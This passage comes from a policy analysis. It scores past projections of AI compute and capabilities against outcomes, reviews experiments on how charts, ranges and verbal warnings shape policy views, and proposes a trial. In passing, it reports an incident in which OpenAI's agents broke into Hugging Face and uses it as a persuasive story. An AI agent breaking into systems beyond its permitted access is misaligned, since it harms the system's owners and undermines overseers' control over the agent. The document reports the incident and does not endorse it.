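| Amodei, Senate testimony | July 2023 | AI may fill in the missing steps of a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | Developers could not rule out serious help to novices | About right, on weak evidence |
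| UK's first 2030 scenarios | Written 2023 | Five possible futures, none a forecast | 2030 | One already looks impossible | Not yet due |
| Interim international report | May 2024 | 40–100 times the compute of 2023's largest models | End of 2026 | About 10 times | Too high |
| Interim international report | May 2024 | Training methods 3–20 times more efficient | End of 2026 | About 27 times | Probably too low |
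| Bengio and colleagues | January 2025 | Roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest models | End of 2026 | About 10 times | Too high |
| Bengio and colleagues | January 2025 | 10,000 times | 2030 | About 10 times | Not yet due |
| METR, letter to the White House | March 2025 | Month-long tasks at expert level | March 2030 | Week-long tasks, half the time | Not yet due, probably too low |
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | 103–306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | No reliable count | Not yet due |
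| Epoch AI | May 2025 | About 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | No reliable count | Due in weeks, probably too high |
| Hammond, House testimony | September 2025 | Eight-hour tasks | May to November 2026 | About 12 hours in February | Too low |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Tasks of several hours, at 80% success | 2027 | Roughly 7–10 hours | Too low |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Tasks of several days, at 80% success | 2030 | Roughly 7–10 hours | Not yet due, probably too low |
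| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Even chance of 55%, then 75%, on hard maths problems | 2027, 2030 | Probably above 80% | Too low |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | 3,000 times today's compute | 2030 | No known run larger than Grok 4's | Not yet due |
| Cotra, personal forecast | January 2026 | 24-hour tasks, at 50% success | End of 2026 | About 40 hours | Too low |

### Compute came in below the projections

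Lohn and Musser calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training the largest model would cost more than annual US GDP by 2026. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026, roughly 1/60,000 of US GDP. If the doubling trend had continued, the largest training run would have reached about 10³³ FLOP by now, more than a million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

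Lohn and Musser extended the trend in computing power to show that money, chip supply and engineering would break it, and concluded that AI could not keep advancing on computing power alone. Their conclusion has held up well. Growth in computing power slowed to four- or fivefold a year, far below the extended trend, and Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

The later projections assumed much slower growth, about fourfold a year, and still came out high. Fourfold annual growth compounds to 64-fold over three years, near the middle of the 2024 range. Eight months later, Bengio and colleagues gave the same growth rate but projected "roughly 100x", the top of the earlier range, which would require 4.6-fold growth a year.

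Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute as Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, and about 25 times as much as GPT-4, both less than a 40-fold increase.

The shortfall is recent. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 19 months after Gemini Ultra, and used about 10 times as much training compute. That is growth of about 4.3-fold a year, in line with the projection. At that rate the largest run would now be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 80 times Gemini Ultra's, but no known run has been larger than Grok 4's.

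Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that the largest training runs may have grown more slowly than projected because companies need time to build data centres and because researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. A run at the low end of the 2024 projection, about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would therefore have taken at least 400,000. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs had grown 4.6-fold a year, they would have needed a rapidly rising share of the new chips.

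These verdicts could still change, because most developers keep their compute secret and one of them may have trained a larger model. But when Anthropic disclosed its compute, outsiders' estimates turned out to be too high. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that the large model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be 30 times the compute used for Gemini Ultra, so the model would fall outside the range projected for 2024 as well as miss the date.

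The 2024 experts made the opposite error about efficiency, projecting that training methods would use compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently by the end of 2026. At the 2026 edition's best estimate of threefold a year, the gain over three years is 27-fold, though the uncertainty in that estimate allows for 8-fold to 216-fold. The two errors roughly cancel. Multiplying the 2024 ranges for compute and efficiency gives 120 to 2,000 times as much effective compute, and the outcome of about 270 times (10 × 27) falls within that range, although a range that wide is easy to hit.

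Both compute projections for 2030 now look demanding because they require faster growth than the recent trend of fivefold a year. If no secret training run has used more compute than Grok 4's, compute would have to grow 5.6-fold a year from now to reach 10,000 times Gemini Ultra's by the end of 2030, and 7.4-fold a year to reach 3,000 times Grok 4's.

### Abilities arrived early

Hammond's eight-hour workday, which he expected in 8 to 14 months, took about five, going by METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

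In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues start from tasks that take a person 30 minutes and that AI completes 80% of the time. If that task length doubles every seven months from August 2025, it reaches nearly three hours at the start of 2027 and about eight hours by the end of that year, which fits the projection of "several hours by 2027". If the usual ratio between 50% and 80% time horizons holds, AI could already do tasks that take a person 7 to 10 hours.

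The ratio between the 50% and 80% figures may no longer hold. Readers commenting on the post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% figures for recent models had grown more slowly than the 50% ones. Even if the 80% figure were 12 times shorter than the 50% figure, it would still be over three hours, so the projection came true before 2027.

"Several days by 2030" is harder to score because "several days" could mean working days or round-the-clock work, and "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year. The same trend gives about 95 hours at the start of 2030 and 280 at the end, which is 12 and 35 eight-hour working days, or 4 and 12 days of round-the-clock work. If "several days" means three working days, agents would reach that around the start of 2028 even if progress slowed to the old seven-month doubling time.

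The phrase "at or above the level of human experts" in METR's letter has the same problem. If it means 80% success, agents would reach a time horizon of one working month in early 2028 at the recent growth rate, or between spring and late summer 2029 at the older rate. Both dates fall before METR's deadline of March 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, who gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level questions in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems. GPT-5 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath's three original tiers, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 174. If that relationship held, AI passed the experts' 2030 figure about four years early. This evidence is indirect, and the tiers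 don't exactly match the forecast's wording.

METR's letter also quotes two AI executives, but only one of their predictions can be checked. One wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and because of the word "may", no outcome could contradict this. The other, Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, so his prediction could still come true next year. Results on ordinary office work make this look unlikely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

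### The biology warning and the first UK scenarios

The window in Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In the interim international report, experts found no strong evidence that current models posed this risk. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited experiments in which a model sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access, and noted that one company had raised its own risk rating from low to medium. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

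The timing fits the early end of Amodei's window. But failing to rule something out is weaker evidence than showing it, and a good written plan does not demonstrate laboratory skill. His warning applied only without safeguards, which companies did add, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether he was right.

The UK Government Office for Science wrote its first set of 2030 scenarios in 2023 and published them in 2025. It didn't assign them likelihoods that could be scored, but one of the five already looks wrong. In "AI Disappoints", the best systems of 2030 are only a little better than those of 2023, which the growth in METR's time horizons since 2023 has ruled out.

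### Slope, starting point or measure

The largest errors came from the slope of the trend. OpenAI's 2018 trend, which was steep and recent, overshot, while the seven-month doubling time for task length, an average over six years, undershot. Neither relying on recent data nor relying on the long-run average would have worked in both cases.

METR's original paper suggested that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes that suggestion as "pretty speculative" at the time because it rested on six data points. Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months in February 2026, just after METR published more data that pointed to the faster rate.

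Lohn and Musser's method does better than either rule. They asked what the trend would require by a given date and whether anyone could supply it. The same check on chips would have cast doubt on the 2024 compute range. It works less well for abilities, because no known budget limits the length of tasks AI can do. *METR Time Horizons* tries a version of this check, arguing that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning and would fade in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training took up a large share of compute spending. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this yet.

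Wrong starting points caused less error, though they account for some of the misses. Hammond started from METR's first estimate for GPT-5. The revised estimate of 3.6 hours is 1.15 doublings short of a workday, instead of nearly two. At the faster of his two rates, 1.15 doublings take four and a half months, which moves the projected date to early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out.

In December 2024, Cotra predicted that AI companies' annualised revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion. She suspects that the baseline from the survey she used was wrong and that the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that figure gives $24 billion, so the baseline would explain more than half of the error.

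Whether a projection proves correct can depend on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. The post gives about four times as the gap expected beforehand and describes more than 100 as plausible. A ratio of five would put today's best models past a working month on such tasks, more than three years before METR's deadline. Yet in Hong's test, none of the models did office work to an employee's standard. An official who reads "month-long tasks" needs to know which kind of task is meant, which matters more here than getting the year right.

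### Cotra's forecasts

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her forecast is a useful check on whether an informed individual does better than a trend line. Her median was 24 hours, which was closer to the outcome than the long-run trend was. She gave a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

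Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours.

With less than four weeks of the year left, METR's longest result is about 40 hours. That is at the upper edge of the forecaster's January range and 1.7 times her January median. Her revised guess was at least 2.5 times that result, so she was right to raise her forecast but so far has raised it too much. METR might still publish a longer result this year. She also made the revised guess about the kind of tasks METR had then, before it added harder and more open-ended ones.

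Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, based on one more year of growth at the existing rate of 15.5 points. Bogaart and colleagues reported 174 in November.

Her forecasts a year earlier, in December 2024, had instead overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark she was asked about. The exception was FrontierMath, where the top score jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after she registered her prediction. So forecasts of AI abilities aren't always too low, even when the same person makes them using much the same approach.

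AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The date moved partly because the group had switched to METR's new task set, so some of the change may reflect the new test rather than new abilities.

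### How much a small set of verdicts can show

Projections of compute were too high and projections of ability too low, probably for the same reason. If researchers find ways to improve models with less compute, companies need fewer enormous training runs and models still gain abilities sooner. An official who used compute as a stand-in for ability would have seen it grow about 10-fold instead of the projected 100-fold, and might have concluded that AI was slowing down.

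The evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Seven verdicts fit the pattern, with three compute projections judged too high and four ability projections, including Cotra's, judged too low. If each verdict were an independent coin toss, the chance of all seven fitting would be 1 in 128. But Hammond, Bengio and colleagues, and Cotra all relied on METR's time horizons, and the 2024 and 2025 compute projections extend much the same trend. Epoch AI, which produces the main compute series, also had a researcher in the writing group for the interim report and another for the 2026 edition. That leaves about four independent projections, and the chance of all four fitting the pattern would be 1 in 16.

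Scoring ability projections before their target dates also favours the verdict that they were too low. If someone projects that AI will do tasks of several hours by 2027, rapid progress can prove the projection too low in 2026, but nothing can prove it too high until 2027 is over. This doesn't affect the compute results, since those projections were for the end of 2026, and if compute had passed them early, that would have shown up too.

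People also tend to choose which projections to score after they know what happened, and the memorable ones are often the extreme ones. Lohn and Musser's figure is still remembered because it was absurd, as they intended. A fairer test would list every dated claim in a fixed set of documents before anyone looked up the outcomes. The survey that collected Cotra's 2025 predictions came close to this, because all participants answered the same questions in advance and the answers were published afterwards.

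Changes to the test are the hardest problem to fix. METR's old tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can score Hammond's 24-hour forecast on the tasks that existed when she made it. Re-estimating older models' horizons on the new tasks helps because it puts the starting point and the outcome on the same scale. On that scale, the faster end of Hammond's projection was about right. A government that publishes such a projection could name the task set and success rate, and say what it will do if either changes.

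Task length may stop being a useful unit before the 2030 projections can be checked. Cotra points out that very few tasks inherently take a year. Most large software projects consist of many tasks of a few weeks each, which a team can divide among its members. If that is largely true, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any size by splitting them up. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, working in parallel. On that scale, a month-long task would be much harder than what METR meant by one in 2025.

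## Experiments on charts, numbers and verbal warnings

Most research on how people read trends comes from outside AI. No published experiment seems to have shown some people a chart of AI capabilities and given others a verbal warning, then compared their views on policy. The closest evidence suggests that a good chart helps people understand a trend but does little to change which policies they support. A true story about something AI has done may persuade people more than a chart or a verbal warning, though there is much less evidence for this.

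### Extending an exponential trend

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a short series of exponentially growing numbers and asked them to continue it. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the result in a model. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b each period, people continue it as if the factor were e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. They know they should multiply, but they use far too small a factor.

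At METR's original seven-month doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 380-fold in five years. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect it to grow 3.3-fold over those five years, which is how much the trend grows in one year.

Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students series that ran from 3 to 148 or higher, some with three numbers and others with five or seven. For the series ending in 148, the correct continuation was about 8,100. In their fitted model, a typical answer was about 780 for students who saw three numbers and about 320 for those who saw seven. The students who saw fewer numbers were more willing to write down a large number, but they were no more sensitive to growth. If this carries over to charts, adding more models to METR's graph will not help readers see where the line is going.

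Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the 1975 experiment had serious design flaws that later researchers overlooked when citing it. Newer work still finds the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential scatterplots. People extended the linear ones accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. The error was smaller when the graph used a logarithmic axis or showed a clean curve instead of scattered points.

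*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people did considerably better with falling series than with rising ones. Some AI trends can be shown either way. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, and people may find this falling series easier to extend than the matching rise in efficiency.

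### Correcting the error

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies, run with Americans in the second half of March 2020, that tested whether understanding exponential growth changes policy views. In one, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46%.

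In the next study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume steady growth. Their guesses were closer to the real curve than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more (P = 0.019, meaning a difference at least that large would arise about 2% of the time if the sentences had no effect).

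In the last study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then guessed the number of cases 15 days later. Half of them made four intermediate guesses first. This group's final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed only once, and the group was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues don't report how much support rose, so the studies are decent evidence that it rose but not that the effect was large.

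Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that working year by year made no difference. This was probably because their participants had to work out the growth rate from the numbers, and repeating a wrong rate in small steps gives the same wrong answer. Lammers and colleagues gave people the right rate, and the steps helped them apply it. A briefing on AI could do the same by giving the doubling time and then listing the values, such as 40 hours now, 80 hours in under four months and 160 hours in a little over seven.

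People also seem to understand exponential growth better from doubling times than from growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that students underestimated growth less when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily percentage increase. Most still underestimated how many cases a slower spread would prevent, and by more than their own growth estimates implied. When asked how much time a measure would gain, the median student answered correctly.

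This would be easy to copy in AI policy. Suppose a rule lengthened the doubling time in METR's trend from 3.6 months to seven. Task length would then take about 14 months, instead of seven, to grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours. "The rule gives us seven more months to prepare" is probably easier to grasp than the difference between two growth rates.

The effect on policy support is harder to generalize to AI. Epidemic charts showed the harm directly, and staying at home was an obvious way to reduce it. Someone who correctly extends METR's line still has to work out what a 40-hour task means for a hospital or a bank, and then which rule would help. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked because the virus was personal and constantly in the news. AI was much less prominent in most people's lives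 when METR first published its chart, though it has become more prominent since.

### Logarithmic and linear axes

Most capability charts use a logarithmic axis, and Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, give the clearest evidence of what that does to ordinary readers. In April 2020 they showed 2,074 US adults the same curve of COVID-19 deaths, on a linear axis for about half of them and on a logarithmic axis for the rest. They then asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more, repeated the question for an invented disease, and asked for a prediction one week ahead. Their regressions imply these results:

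| | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, COVID-19 deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Right answer, invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Prediction inside the 95% range of a statistical forecast | 41% | 30% |
| Prediction outside the 99% range | 53% | 64% |

A score of 10% on a question with two main answers is far worse than guessing. People apparently read the height of the line as an amount, so they took a flattening curve on the logarithmic axis to mean fewer new deaths when there were more. Readers can easily make the same mistake with METR's chart, because the rise from 4 minutes to 40 minutes takes up as much height as the rise from 4 hours to 40 hours.

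Romano and colleagues also conclude that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but their data don't support this well. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the axis made no significant difference to support for closing businesses, the preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for them (P-values from 0.46 to 0.97). The effects appear only after adjusting for other variables, including how well people understood the graph, which the axis itself changed. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made alike. The safer reading is that the axis had a big effect on understanding and little or none on policy views.

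In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a logarithmic graph, another a linear graph and a third no graph. There was essentially no difference between the groups in support for staying at home or in when people expected to go back to work. But 54% of respondents already gave the measures 10 out of 10, and most had probably seen many such graphs in the news. Charts could change more minds about AI, where fewer people have settled views.

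In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) found that 122 participants extended exponential growth better on a logarithmic axis, where they only had to continue a straight line. This seems to contradict the findings of Romano's team, but Romano's participants had to judge how much was added, not where the line goes next. A briefing that needs to convey both should probably include a linear and a logarithmic chart, with the values in hours written beside the points on the logarithmic one.

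### Whether a chart adds persuasion

People sometimes worry that charts persuade merely by looking scientific, an idea that owes a lot to *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014). Participants read a description of a new drug, and some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated information already in the text. In a study with 61 participants, 97% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who did not.

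In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) tried four times to replicate this, with 623 people in total, and failed each time. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but the effect was probably very small.

Distorted charts may mislead people less than critics fear. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed people a line chart of a rising trend, drawn either normally or with the bottom of the vertical axis cut off so that the rise looked steeper. The distortion affected neither their opinion of the trend nor their estimates of the increase. Only the context in which the chart appeared changed their opinions.

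These findings are mildly reassuring about capability charts, since we shouldn't expect METR's chart to persuade people just by looking scientific. They don't settle whether its content persuades people, because Tal and Wansink's chart was decorative, while METR's shows six years of measurements that would take several sentences to describe.

### Ranges and hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more, though still not by much. These results give little support to the assumption, common among officials who cut intervals from summaries, that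 an interval would make the figure look unreliable.

The experiments used figures such as unemployment and migration, whose ranges are usually much narrower than METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers might well trust a number less if they learned that the true value could be five times higher. That would be reasonable, and it isn't a reason to leave out the interval.

Readers also disagree about what verbal hedges mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to put numbers on sentences from its reports, and in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) they extended the test to 24 countries. People's numbers were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended,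 but they matched the panel's meaning better when the sentence gave the range next to the word.

Readers face the same difficulty when the UK Government Office for Science writes that AI systems "will likely" be more autonomous by 2030. If the office means at least two chances in three, it could make that clear by adding just "(more than 66%)".

Policymakers may see an interval and still not use it in a decision. Vivalt and Coville, in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), ran experiments with officials and practitioners at workshops organised with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They showed participants results from studies of development programmes and measured how participants' estimates changed. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and they took too little account of how precise each result was. They are about the closest experimental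 subjects to the readers of an AI briefing, although the evidence they saw was about programmes such as cash transfers. Readers would probably find an interval harder to ignore if the briefing turned it into an earliest and a latest date.

### Messages about AI

The AI experiment closest to testing a trend varied a forecast date, the kind of date an official gets by extending a capability trend. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) told some of their 2,440 US participants that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. A control group received no such message. Taken together, the three messages made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones.

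The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the four groups were the same size, each had 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. The warning in the next experiment had a smaller effect, about 0.14.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation, which contained no charts or trend figures. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

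A verbal warning can therefore raise demand for government action. But the pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers, and people may have responded to the promise as well as the warning. The effects on specific policies were weaker and less clear, since even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for regulation and redistribution. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what people will do. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

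Making a distant problem feel closer has had a similarly limited effect in other fields. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters written as if by people living with climate change in 2050. Readers felt more empathy for those people but showed no detectable change in support for climate policy or in donations.

Other experiments compare one kind of warning with another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. They found no such effect in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK.

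Such warnings may still be a poor way to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

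They partly blame exponential growth bias. They think scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, feel unrealistic to people who can't picture that kind of growth. This may be right, but a comparison of themes can't show it. A better test, following Lammers and colleagues, would be to teach half the participants how repeated doubling works and see whether they take the scenario more seriously than the other half.

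Concrete cases look more promising than charts. Battiston and colleagues mention an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Focus groups provide similar but weaker evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reaction to a message about AI risk as they heard it. In July the message relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants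 hadn't heard of, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures, and there was no control group. The August script also changed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. Still, the result fits the pattern in Congress, where members asked about incidents far more readily than about doubling times. Participants had already supported the proposed rules in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the story may have changed how plausible the danger seemed more than what people wanted done.

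Prior knowledge also affects how people respond. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. The audience chose to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the wider public.

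*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave short readings about AI risk to people with at least a year's experience or master's-level knowledge of machine learning, and none of the readings changed these specialists' beliefs significantly either. A legislator's staff probably falls somewhere between the Harvard newcomers and these specialists in expertise, which is a reason to test staff directly.

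### Legislators, mayors and policy advisers

Only one of the well-known field experiments on officials is about AI. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some were more generic. The researchers then tracked engagement, such as clicks on links. Legislators engaged about equally with stories and expert information, and more with either than with the generic emails.

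This is the best evidence on how legislators respond to different kinds of AI message, and it favors neither facts nor stories. However, a click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was interested. It doesn't show whether the legislator believed the message or would vote differently. The expert information also wasn't a capability trend.

Hjort and colleagues' *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) also measured what governments did, in two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, cared more about studies with larger samples, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

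This is the strongest result for the view that evidence changes policy, but a reminder letter is cheap, popular with treasurers and entirely within a mayor's power. The research also gave mayors a specific action to take, which a capability trend doesn't, so a trend would probably have a much smaller effect.

Officials and their advisers can also be slow to accept unwelcome results. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to predict the results of a field trial, and their predictions were much too optimistic. Telling some of them that a pilot had found no effect did not change their predictions, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to this information.

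Forecasters who specialise in updating do somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a trial that tested whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved much closer together, but it isn't clear whether this was because of the trial results or because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

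### A trial that would answer the question

Several registered trials come close to making this comparison. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about whether technology replaces workers or makes them more productive. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to test six kinds of information on up to 4,000 people, including information about job disruption and privacy. Neither design includes a capability trend. Fossett et al. (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, study beliefs about technological progress. Their design may include a capability trend, but the registry keeps it hidden until the study is complete.

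A direct test would give each participant one page, chosen at random:

| Group | Content of the page |
|---|---|
| Comparison | An AI topic with no forecast or warning |
| Warning | AI agents are rapidly becoming able to do long pieces of work, and lawmakers may have little time to prepare |
| Figures | The software tasks that agents finish half the time took people about an hour in early 2025 and about 40 hours in late 2026 |
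| Chart | The same figures on a graph, with the models in between |
| Incident | What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face |

Comparing the warning and figures groups would show what numbers add, and comparing the figures and chart groups would show what the picture adds. All the pages should end with the same request to lawmakers, so that no group responds to a promise the others didn't see. The comparison page should take as long to read as the others. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on science funding, matched its placebo task to the main one by having both groups use the same interactive writing tool, with the placebo group writing about things like meeting a celebrity.

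Half of the people in the figures and chart groups should also see the confidence intervals, to test whether van der Bles and colleagues' result holds for estimates as uncertain as METR's.

Researchers should ask the policy questions before any questions about the chart, as Romano and colleagues did, because a quiz makes people study a graph harder than they normally would. The policies should include some that would speed up AI, such as faster permits for data centres, since a steep line could raise support for those too. Participants would then say when they expect AI to complete a month-long task and explain what a 50% success rate means. The researchers should ask the policy questions again a month later and offer a real choice, such as whether to book a briefing.

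The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, the researchers need roughly

people per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where d is the difference and s is the standard deviation of the answers, about 0.48 for a yes-or-no question to which 64% say yes. An effect as large as that of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, 6.7 points, needs about 800 people per group. But the interesting comparison is between two messages that both have some effect, and the gap between them is probably smaller. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 4,000 people per group, or 20,000 for all five.

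Recruiting 20,000 officials is not feasible. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an earlier survey that reached 690. With a sample that size split into two groups, an experiment could detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more. The experiment with officials would be better if it dropped most of the groups and compared only the chart with the warning. The public sample could be used to test finer distinctions.

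State legislators are easier to reach in large numbers by email, as Schiff and Schiff showed. A trial that split 7,000 of them into two groups could detect a difference in click rates of roughly 2 percentage points if about 10% clicked on a link. The researchers could check the public record for a year to see which legislators sponsored AI bills and whether those bills tightened or loosened the rules. Sponsorship is much closer to a vote than a click is, but few legislators sponsor such bills, so the trial could detect only a large effect on it.

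## The argument that progress has stalled, so regulation can wait

A trend line can persuade lawmakers to act only if they believe it is still rising, and some people in Washington have argued that it isn't. Their case starts from a plateau claim, the claim that AI progress has stopped or sharply slowed. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Larger models no longer bring large gains.
2. Dangerous abilities are therefore far away.
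3. New rules can therefore wait.

Officials rarely make the whole argument at once. The claim about larger models has come mostly from journalists and engineers, and officials have drawn conclusions from it. Each claim can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Pretraining at OpenAI did stall

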